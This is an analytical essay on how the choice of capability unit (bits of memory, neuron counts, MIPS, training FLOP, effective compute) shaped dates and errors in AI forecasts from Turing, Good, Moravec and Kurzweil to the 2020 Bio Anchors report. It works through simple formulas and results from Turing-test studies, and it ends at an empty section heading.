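# How the choice of capability unit shaped errors in long-range AI forecasts

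## How a forecast gets from a unit of measurement to a date

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) give a year, or a range of years, by which machines will match people at most mental work. Alan Turing made an early forecast in 1950, about how well computers would imitate people in conversation by 2000, and researchers were still publishing new ones in 2026. Nobody can directly measure how far a computer is from a human mind, so most forecasters have used a proxy for capability, such as bits of memory, nerve cells, operations per second, or the number of calculations used to train a model. This proxy is the capability unit, and the choice of unit has shaped both the dates forecasters gave and the errors in them.

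Forecasters nearly always do the same calculation, whatever unit they use. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at a well-known forecast from 2020, Scott Alexander reduces it to two questions: how much computing human-level AI would take, and how fast the industry's supply of computing is growing. He writes that the date is then "a matter of simple division". The division is between logarithms, because the supply grows exponentially.

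Call R the amount of the unit that the target needs, A the amount available now, and g the factor by which the available amount grows each year. After t years the supply is A × gᵗ. Set that equal to R, solve for t, and the result is

years = log(R/A) / log(g)

A target that needs 1,000 times today's supply is ten years away if the supply doubles every year, and three years away if it grows tenfold every year. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the largest supercomputers of his day within a factor of 100 of a human mind. Growing by a factor of 100 takes ten years at one doubling every 18 months.

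A and g come from records, such as the prices of computers or the sizes of published training runs. R has no such record because nobody had built the machine in question when these forecasters wrote. They usually borrowed R from the brain, the one system that can already do what the machine would have to do. An amount borrowed this way is called an anchor.

### What forecasters count

Neurons are the cells that send and receive the brain's electrical and chemical signals, and a person has a little under 100 billion of them. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. They outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, and their strengths change with experience, so a forecaster who thinks that memory and skill are stored in the connections will prefer to count synapses.

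The roboticist Moravec measured computer power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Later forecasters count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. FLOP is a total, like distance, and FLOP/s is a rate, like speed. A V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or nearly 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day at full speed.

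Training is the process that sets a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is the use of the network afterwards. Both are measured in FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites figures of about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train ResNet-152, an image classifier, and about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture with it. A forecaster who confuses training compute with inference compute can therefore be off by nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of a billion.

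Some newer units are less directly tied to hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, calls a value on that scale "an abstract number" until someone converts it back into scores on particular tests.

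Compute is attractive as a unit partly because it is convenient. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the 2020 forecast notes that compute is fairly easy to measure, while data and algorithms have no standard units. That is a decent reason to count compute, but it doesn't show that a lack of compute is what holds back the target capability. As better evidence, the guide notes that researchers had proposed many successful algorithms decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) goes further, treating data and new algorithms as important mainly because they allow compute to scale.

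### How far an error moves the date

If the true requirement is k times the forecaster's R, the wait becomes log(kR/A) / log(g). Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the date moves by log(k) / log(g) years, regardless of the size of the original gap.

| Growth of the unit | Shift from a tenfold error in R | Shift from a thousandfold error in R | Whole wait for a gap of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
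| Doubling every 18 months | 5.0 years | 14.9 years | 60 years |
| 3.6× a year | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 22 years |
| 10.7× a year | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 12 years |

The 18-month doubling is a familiar pace for computer hardware. The two faster rates are the expected and actual growth of effective compute in Alexander's account of the 2020 forecast. Twelve orders of magnitude is roughly the gap he says the forecast had to cover.

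So a forecaster can be badly wrong about R and still predict roughly the right year. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's invented dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary Moravec defends his forecast this way, saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only seven years or so. That is true if computing power doubles about once a year, but if it doubles every 18 months, the shift is ten years. Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Going from the bottom of that range to the top delays the forecast date by 20 years at the slowest rate in the table and by just under four at the fastest.

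Errors in the growth rate g, by contrast, lengthen or shorten the whole wait proportionally. Replacing 3.6× a year with 10.7× shortens any wait by 46%, which is less than a year for a tenfold gap and ten years for a gap of 10¹². The date therefore depends more on the growth rate, and less on the anchor, when the target is further away.

### Four sources of error

A forecast built this way can go wrong through a wrong conversion factor, a missing input, a wrong growth rate or an unclear target.

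A conversion factor is an assumed exchange rate between two units, such as operations per second for each synapse, and most anchors depend on at least one. Moravec estimated what the retina computes and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. He recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that scaling by neuron count gave a figure ten times lower than the one he later got by scaling by volume. Neither method is absurd, but at one doubling every 18 months, the choice between them moves the forecast date by five years. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is "transformative AI"), Cotra (2020) had to convert a model's running speed into a number of parameters. She thought ratios from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second were plausible, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s might have anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. For simplicity, she divided the running speed by about 30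 to get the number of parameters.

Forecasts that use newer units still need a way to convert compute into capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) begins by assuming that some function maps effective training compute to time horizon. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the future supply of compute fairly tractable to forecast, but its translation into capability much harder. If each further step in capability takes exponentially more compute, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress, but if capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. They do not think anyone can say for certain which will happen.

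A forecast can have a sound exchange rate and still have a missing input, meaning that its unit leaves out something the target needs. FLOP/s leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, and Carlsmith notes that a processor without enough of either sits idle, however fast it can do arithmetic. Hardware analysts face the same problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index for comparing inference hardware that adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s.

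Learning is a bigger omission. A computer with the brain's processing speed needs the right software to do anything interesting, and running a model takes far less computation than training one. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games of Go against itself during training. Switching from FLOP/s to training compute corrects only part of the omission, by counting the computation that training uses, along with data, to produce software nobody knows how to write by hand. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes grind, where effort and resources will reach the goal, from insight, where somebody must first have an unexpected idea. Most forecasts that extrapolate computer power assume that grind is enough.

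Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of the same objection. In his view, the date depends on the supply of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could graph only the supply. This was a fair criticism of forecasts that counted operations per second. It applies less to forecasts that use effective compute, because measurements of algorithmic progress quantify some of the growth in knowledge, though forecasters still have to guess how much compute each level of knowledge requires.

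The growth rate g is easy to get wrong because it is usually the product of several trends. Genewein and colleagues multiply better hardware (1.5× a year), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×) to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×. They also cite an estimate of 6× for algorithms, which would raise the product to 22.5×. A gap of 10¹² would then close in about nine years, compared with about eleven at 11.25×.

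Multiplying the trends also assumes that they are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that, for language models, 88% of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, comes from innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of compute. If that is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who adjusted only the spending term would still have g too high. The paper also finds that the measured rate depends on which older algorithm the researcher picks for comparison, and that this choice can make progress look unlimited or nonexistent.

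An unclear target can cause larger errors than any of the problems above. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI. Even a thousandfold error in R would not move a date by 69 years at any of the growth rates in the table. In a single paper, Moravec predicted a supercomputer with enough power in about a decade and a machine cheap enough to be worth using in the 2020s. Cotra asked when a project could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI observes, this is narrower than asking when such AI will exist, but people often read her answer as a date for the broader question.

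### Judging a forecast after the fact

A forecast is too early if its date passes before the capability arrives. It is too late if the capability arrives first.

The formula gives the year in which the supply of the unit reaches R. The capability comes that year only if R is enough and nothing else is missing, which is a separate prediction that can fail even if the year is right. Yudkowsky's example is Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. He expected human-level AI at the same time, but it did not arrive. Even if a computing trend has held for decades, that is not evidence that a given amount of computing will produce AI. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that when a date comes from a well-established computing trend, the reader still has to trust the forecaster's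 opinion that this much computing will lead to AI.

A brain anchor can also make a forecast too late. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, given the right software, and observes that this is easier to show than how much is strictly required. A more efficient design than the brain would need less. Yudkowsky is confident that such designs are possible, partly because chips can carry out billions of sequential steps per second, while a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second. If he is right, the anchor makes the estimate of R too high and the forecast date later, but missing software also delays the actual arrival. Errors like these can offset each other, so a forecast may give the right year despite a poor estimate of R.

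A forecast can be judged only provisionally while its date is still in the future. Alexander considers a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, and cites a recalculation of a successor model that gives 2030 when it uses newer growth rates. That is good evidence that the old growth rate was wrong. But 2030 is also a forecast, and it depends on a value of R that nobody has confirmed, so the older date looks too late but has not yet been proved so. Even an early arrival would not refute every forecast with a late median, because a median is only the year by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance.

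Anyone can compare A and g with the record each year, but R is harder to test. The first real check on R comes when the capability arrives, or when the supply has been well above R for years and the capability is still absent.

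## Storage and neuron counts, 1947–1970

Turing measured capability by computer memory, in bits. His *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* introduced the London Mathematical Society to the ACE, an electronic computer he was designing. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Imitation Game*, he put the memory of a human brain at about 10¹⁰ bits. The ACE had room for about 200,000, which he compared to the memory of a minnow. By these figures, the brain had about 50,000 times as much memory as the ACE.

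Three years later, Turing added a target and a date in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer pretending to be a person, and has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

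By then, estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing favored the lower values. He thought people used only a very small fraction of that storage for the higher types of thinking, and most of the rest for retaining visual impressions. This reasoning led him to a figure of 10⁹ bits, about half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Turing's fifty years came from his estimate of programming time, not from a trend in memory. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and reckoned that about sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish in fifty years, if they threw nothing away. He considered 10⁷ bits practicable with the techniques of 1950, so the gap in memory was only a factor of 100, or ten years at one doubling every 18 months. He also thought machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because their parts already worked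 about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day for fifty years would produce 1.1 billion digits. Turing seems to have assumed that the program would fill the memory, so that 10⁹ digits measured both the machine's storage and the work of programming it. But he calculated the size of the team from the fifty-year forecast. Three hundred people could have done the same work in ten years, and he gave no reason for preferring fifty. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

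He also wanted a quicker method than writing the whole program by hand, so he suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teaching it. He assumed this would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

### One brain, several storage figures

Later estimates of the brain's memory did not converge on Turing's figure. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) compared several. The highest, about 10²⁰ bits, came from the mathematician John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) and covers all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime. Other researchers counted synapses and allowed a few bits for each, which gave roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits.

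In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, instead measured what people remember. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would count. To correct for lucky and intelligent guesses, Landauer subtracted the scores of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the remainder by the time spent memorising and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

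| What the estimate counts | Bits | Added wait, compared with 10⁹ bits, at one doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Material a person retains | a little over 10⁹ | almost none |
| Total storage, as Turing reported it | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ | 5 to 30 years |
| A few bits for each synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 20 to 30 years |
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime | 10²⁰ | 55 years |

The estimates cover eleven orders of magnitude because they count different things. Von Neumann's figure is closer to the amount of information that passes through the brain than to the amount stored there, and Merkle thinks it is almost certainly too high as a measure of memory. He also distrusts the synapse figures, because the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. Landauer's method avoids that problem, but it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, as well as the short-term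 memory people use while thinking.

Landauer's total also only weakly confirms Turing's 10⁹, because Turing reached his figure by setting visual memories aside, while Landauer included pictures and found that people retain them at the same rate as words. If Landauer was right, visual impressions don't make up most of what people remember, and Turing's reason for discounting the brain's capacity so heavily is much weaker.

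### Good's neurons and dollars

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good preferred to count neurons. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, he put the number at about 10¹⁰ for the whole brain, half of them in the cortex. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1988, centred on 1978.

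In his next sentence Good cited the number of neurons as an argument against this date. In its favor, he expected that within ten years electronic units would be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and he thought deliberate design would waste less effort than evolution had. He never combined these points into a calculation. He thought a machine costing about $100 million might be good enough to start designing better machines, and that an "explosion" would follow.

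Good named 1978 again in a 1962 paper, which Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes at length. This time he put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and only the last million were in human form, so Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

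Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) returned to neuron counts and put a price on them. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Simulating all the neurons of a brain might be possible for $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That total is 200 times Good's central estimate of three years earlier and 20 times the top of his earlier range. Good doubted that anyone would invest so much. He measured the machine's value in "keyneses", after an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and he expected investors to offer no more than a thousandth of a keynes.

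Good concluded from the neuron count that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large artificial neural network. The cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and they work in parallel. Good expected electronic parts to pulse perhaps a million times faster than neurons. If one pulse does the work of one neuron firing, a computer using one part at a time would still be 5,000 times slower than the cortex. But he noted that the brain may do a great deal of redundant work because neurons are unreliable, and that a computer with dependable parts could skip this work.

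He did not see storage as the main obstacle. He wrote that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already hold that many. At 100 bits each, those statements would take up 10⁹ bits. He thought the hard part was finding the right statement quickly.

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" concluded that such a machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. Good assumed that going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence would only double the cost, so the higher target added almost no time to his forecast. The date and the probability do not follow from his neuron count, and his estimate of what the neurons would cost was evidence against both.

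### The case that existing computers were enough

Some of the field's founders thought computers were already powerful enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy believed existing machines were sufficient for human-level AI, but that the theory was missing. McCarthy joked that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's own work on computer vision persuaded him that the machines of the early 1970s were far too weak.

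In the formula's terms, McCarthy held that the supply A had already reached the requirement R. The formula then gives a wait of zero, and any remaining wait depends on ideas, which have no unit. His dates were therefore vague. In the earliest version of the joke that Muehlhauser could find, from 1977, McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and gave a range of five to 500 years. He may have been more hopeful earlier. Muehlhauser cites Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

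Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, came close to the same position in 1961, except on memory. He doubted, but did not rule out, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match people in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, agreed that knowledge was missing and drew a gloomier conclusion. Writing in 1963, he set the brain's ten billion neurons against the few thousand in the best simulated networks. Even with ten billion circuit elements to hand, he added, nobody would know how to connect them up to simulate a brain. Shannon's objection applies to Good's $100 billion as well, because it would have bought the neurons without the wiring diagram. (The neuron count was itself too low. The modern figure of 86 billion would have raised the bill almost ninefold.)

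### How the two dates turned out

Computers reached Turing's 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, well before any of them could play his imitation game. In 1988 Merkle thought a device with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", if people knew how to organise it. By 2014, when skybluetrades published the blog post *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems*, an ordinary desktop computer had far more than 10 gigabytes of storage, which is more than 80 times Turing's figure.

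Machines did not meet Turing's forecast for the game itself until the 2020s. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online version in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed in 49.7% of games. That is well above Turing's 30%, although human players passed in 66%. Interrogators judged one player at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's arrangement, where they compare it directly with a person.

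Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, restored the third player. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and had each interrogator chat with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some of the language models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, while others had only minimal instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

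| System | Judged to be the human, all games | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

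With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people it played against. Both models passed Turing's mark comfortably with the persona. Without it, they still passed overall but failed with the undergraduates. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. Turing's date of 2000 was therefore about 25 years too early, or a little less if one accepts the 2023 result.

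Turing's pass mark was exact but low. ELIZA, a program simple enough to run on 1960s computers, came within three percentage points of it among the online workers. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Passing a five-minute test is a much smaller achievement than human-level AI, and a stricter target would have made Turing's error larger, so the choice of target can't explain why his date was too early.

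Turing's storage estimate might explain part of the delay. LLaMa 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. That is 6,500 times what Turing allowed, though well within his range for the whole brain. Even at four bits per parameter, the model would be 1,600 times larger than he allowed. At one doubling every 18 months, a 6,500-fold increase takes 19 years, which is most of the delay. But the model's result shows only that this much storage is enough. A smaller model might also pass, since much of what LLaMa stores is not needed for five minutes of small talk.

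Turing's larger mistake was to leave out computation. A network of this kind performs about two operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, that it writes. On a machine doing a million operations per second, which by Moravec's account was all that AI researchers had for decades, one word would take about nine days. Electronic parts were a thousand times faster than neurons, but that did not make up for ten billion neurons working at once. Training the network, which replaced the work of Turing's sixty programmers, takes far more computation still. He had the right idea in the child machine, but he estimated the work in teachers' time and assumed that the hardware would be adequate. The main error was a missing input, and a low storage figure probably added to it.

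Good's dates were also too early, since no ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 1978 or by the end of the century. Muehlhauser reports that in 1970 Good moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years in his 1962 paper to 24. Good had no growth rate for artificial neurons and no method for connecting them, so he guessed. His dates never depended on his neuron count, so a wrong count can't explain the error. His description of the machine has held up much better than his dates. He expected a large artificial neural network, working in parallel, that would learn the meanings of words through reinforcement instead of having programmers define them.

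## Operations per second, 1974–2005

Turing thought computers were already fast enough, but Hans Moravec, who was working on robot vision at Stanford in the 1970s, thought they were far too slow. Over the next thirty years he made several estimates of how fast they would have to be to match a person. His estimates rose from 10¹² operations per second to 10¹³ and then to 10¹⁴, because he kept changing how he estimated the computing power equivalent to nerve tissue.

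Moravec's first conversion, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), counted switching events. He treated each neuron as a switch that is either firing or not and can change about once every millisecond. He assumed the brain had 40 billion neurons, which at one bit per change could produce 40 × 10¹² bits per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, produced at most about 10⁷. He put the gap at a factor of about a million. Since a PDP-10 ran at roughly a million instructions per second, this implied about 10¹² operations per second for the brain.

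Moravec got a similar answer from vision. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to an image of a million pixels. He estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand such filters to each of ten images a second. Matching it would therefore take 1.6 million PDP-10s, or perhaps 100,000 if the computer skipped the parts of a picture where a filter would add nothing.

Moravec derived the date from the price of transistors, which had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected a mass market for microprocessors to cut the price of computing a hundredfold in the next five years, then another tenfold in the five after that. A million small computers cost about $1 billion in 1978, so the same computing power would cost $1 million in 1988. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls a more expensive plan from 1974, an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme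 that would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he realised that nobody would pay for it, and he thought a powerful enough supercomputer was about 20 years away.

His adviser McCarthy had read an earlier version of the essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), and replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He argued from Moravec's own figures that if vision takes a thousand filters per image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, one PDP-10 can do everything the visual system does to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, he should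 have been able to demonstrate human vision in slow motion.

McCarthy was right that the machines lacked more than speed, but a program that takes two days per picture is very hard to improve. Moravec's vision program needed several minutes for each frame, so he often waited hours to find out whether a change had helped, and he could not reasonably try ideas that would have made it ten or a hundred times slower. The comparison with the brain covered only running a finished program, but faster computers also let researchers test more programs.

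### Scaling up the retina

By the mid-1980s Moravec had switched to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers know fairly well what it computes, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two directly. In his 1998 paper, Moravec started from the optic nerve, whose million fibres each report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

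10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

That is 100 million MIPS.

The first three factors are rough estimates based on measurements of eyes and experience with vision programs. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) allows "a few hundred" instructions per detection, which would at least double the total, but Moravec did not change it. The last factor is much less certain, and in the same article he called it a "risky extrapolation". In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used weight instead of volume and counted only the 0.02 grams of retina that process images. This gave a factor of 75,000, which is too small a change to matter.

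Moravec's estimate depended heavily on whether he scaled from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count or by volume. In the 1980s he used neuron count, multiplying the same 10⁹ operations per second for the retina by 10,000 to get 10¹³ for the brain. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹². Scaling by volume instead gave 10¹⁴, which is ten to a hundred times higher. This implies that the average brain neuron does the work of 1,000 instructions per second, compared with ten for a retinal neuron.

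Moravec defended this choice in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange of letters that the journal published alongside his paper. Brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and he suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Two small neurons need about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume. The neuroscience modeller Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical, but thought this could make his estimate either too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution had packed more computing into the retina than into ordinary tissue, and too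 low if the need to keep the retina thin and transparent had limited its computing.

Moravec looked for outside support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the near-even match supported the retina estimate.

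This is weak support, because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. The same match would imply an efficiency of about a third if the brain ran at 10¹³ operations per second, and about one part in 6,000 if it ran at 2 × 10¹⁶. Any of these efficiencies is possible for an organ that did not evolve to play chess. At most, the match counts against estimates below about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, and only if Deep Blue's program used its operations as efficiently as Kasparov's brain did.

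### Counting signals at synapses

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did not ask what the brain's signals accomplish. He counted them. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* he multiplied the number of neurons by the connections each one has and by the calculations each connection performs per second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he gave as 10¹⁷. He treated this as an upper limit because the brain often fires large pools of neurons together to make a signal stand out from the noise. For the lower limit he used Moravec's 10¹⁴. Sandberg counted links between columns of about 100 neurons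 and arrived at 10¹⁶.

Moravec counted switching events himself in the 1970s but later stopped trusting the method, telling Sandberg, "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

The two methods require different amounts of knowledge. Somebody who copies every signal can, in principle, reproduce the brain without knowing what any of the signals are for. A programmer limited to 10¹⁴ operations per second has to know what each group of a thousand or so neurons does and replace it with something simpler. Bostrom recognized that researchers might not learn how to do this until they had already built a human-level machine using the method that needs more computation. In a 2005 postscript, he added that researchers had replicated the early stages of hearing and also arrived at about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This supports Moravec better than the chess match does, but hearing,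 like vision, is a sense, and the early processing of sound may be a poor guide to the cortex.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations per second for a simulation of what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for one that includes the important details of every neuron and connection.

Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second is 200 times Moravec's 10¹⁴, a difference of 7.6 doublings. Computing power takes just under eight years to grow that much if it doubles every year, eleven and a half years if every 18 months, and fifteen if every two years. Kurzweil's dates should therefore have been about a decade later than Moravec's.

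Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (*Scientific American*, 2008), Kurzweil expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2020.

The growth rate explains the reversal. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculating machines and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 every year. He expected the doubling time to go on shrinking. The formula he fitted for calculations per second per $1,000 puts one exponential inside another:

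S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023, when S reaches 10¹⁶. In 2000 Kurzweil told an audience that even if he were wrong by a factor of a billion, the delay would be only a quarter of a century. Without further acceleration, the delay would be 30 years at one doubling a year and 45 years at one every 18 months.

Moravec had noticed the same acceleration but did not rely on it. In *Rise of the Robots* he considered a typical personal computer a million times too weak and noted that computing power was doubling every year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 20 doublings, or 20 years, but he allowed 30 or 40. A year later he allowed 20 or 30. His caution about the growth rate added as much as 20 years to his forecast, more than the 200-fold dispute about the brain could have shifted it.

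### Robots with the brains of animals

Moravec also applied his conversion to animals, which gave him forecasts that people could check long before a human-level machine was due. *Rise of the Robots* describes a series of robots, each with the computing power he assigned to a particular animal.

| Comparable animal | MIPS | What the robot could do | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings | Before about 2009 |
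| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, by following fixed programs | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from success and failure | None |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a mental simulation | None |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise | 2040 |

*Robots*, another version of the schedule, puts competence comparable to that of larger mammals at 2030. The dates had already changed once. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) thought a thousandfold increase in computing over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible by around 2001. His date for the human stage changed too. He told commentators on his 1998 paper that he was working "towards AI around 2020", then gave 2040 in *Rise of the Robots* and before 2050 in Moravec (2003). His estimate of the brain's computing power stayed at 10¹⁴ throughout, so it can't explain any of these changes.

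He also said he would be proved wrong if robots had as much computing power as an animal's whole brain and still could not match some of its skills, because computers would then be missing something that brains have. High-end personal computers reached 1,000 MIPS around 2000 and passed the lizard's 5,000 within a few years. His forecast for the lizard stage was too early even though the computing power was available. By 2010 shops sold robot vacuum cleaners, but no single robot could dust, deliver packages, take out the rubbish and do most other simple chores.

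Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of the vertebrates, building abstract reasoning last, on top of perception and movement. The later stages came in a different order, and language models learned to converse and reason from text before any robot could tidy an ordinary house. His 1998 paper also compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. This comparison has held up better, although computers could hold typed conversations earlier than he expected and have taken longer to match human hands and legs.

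### When the hardware arrived

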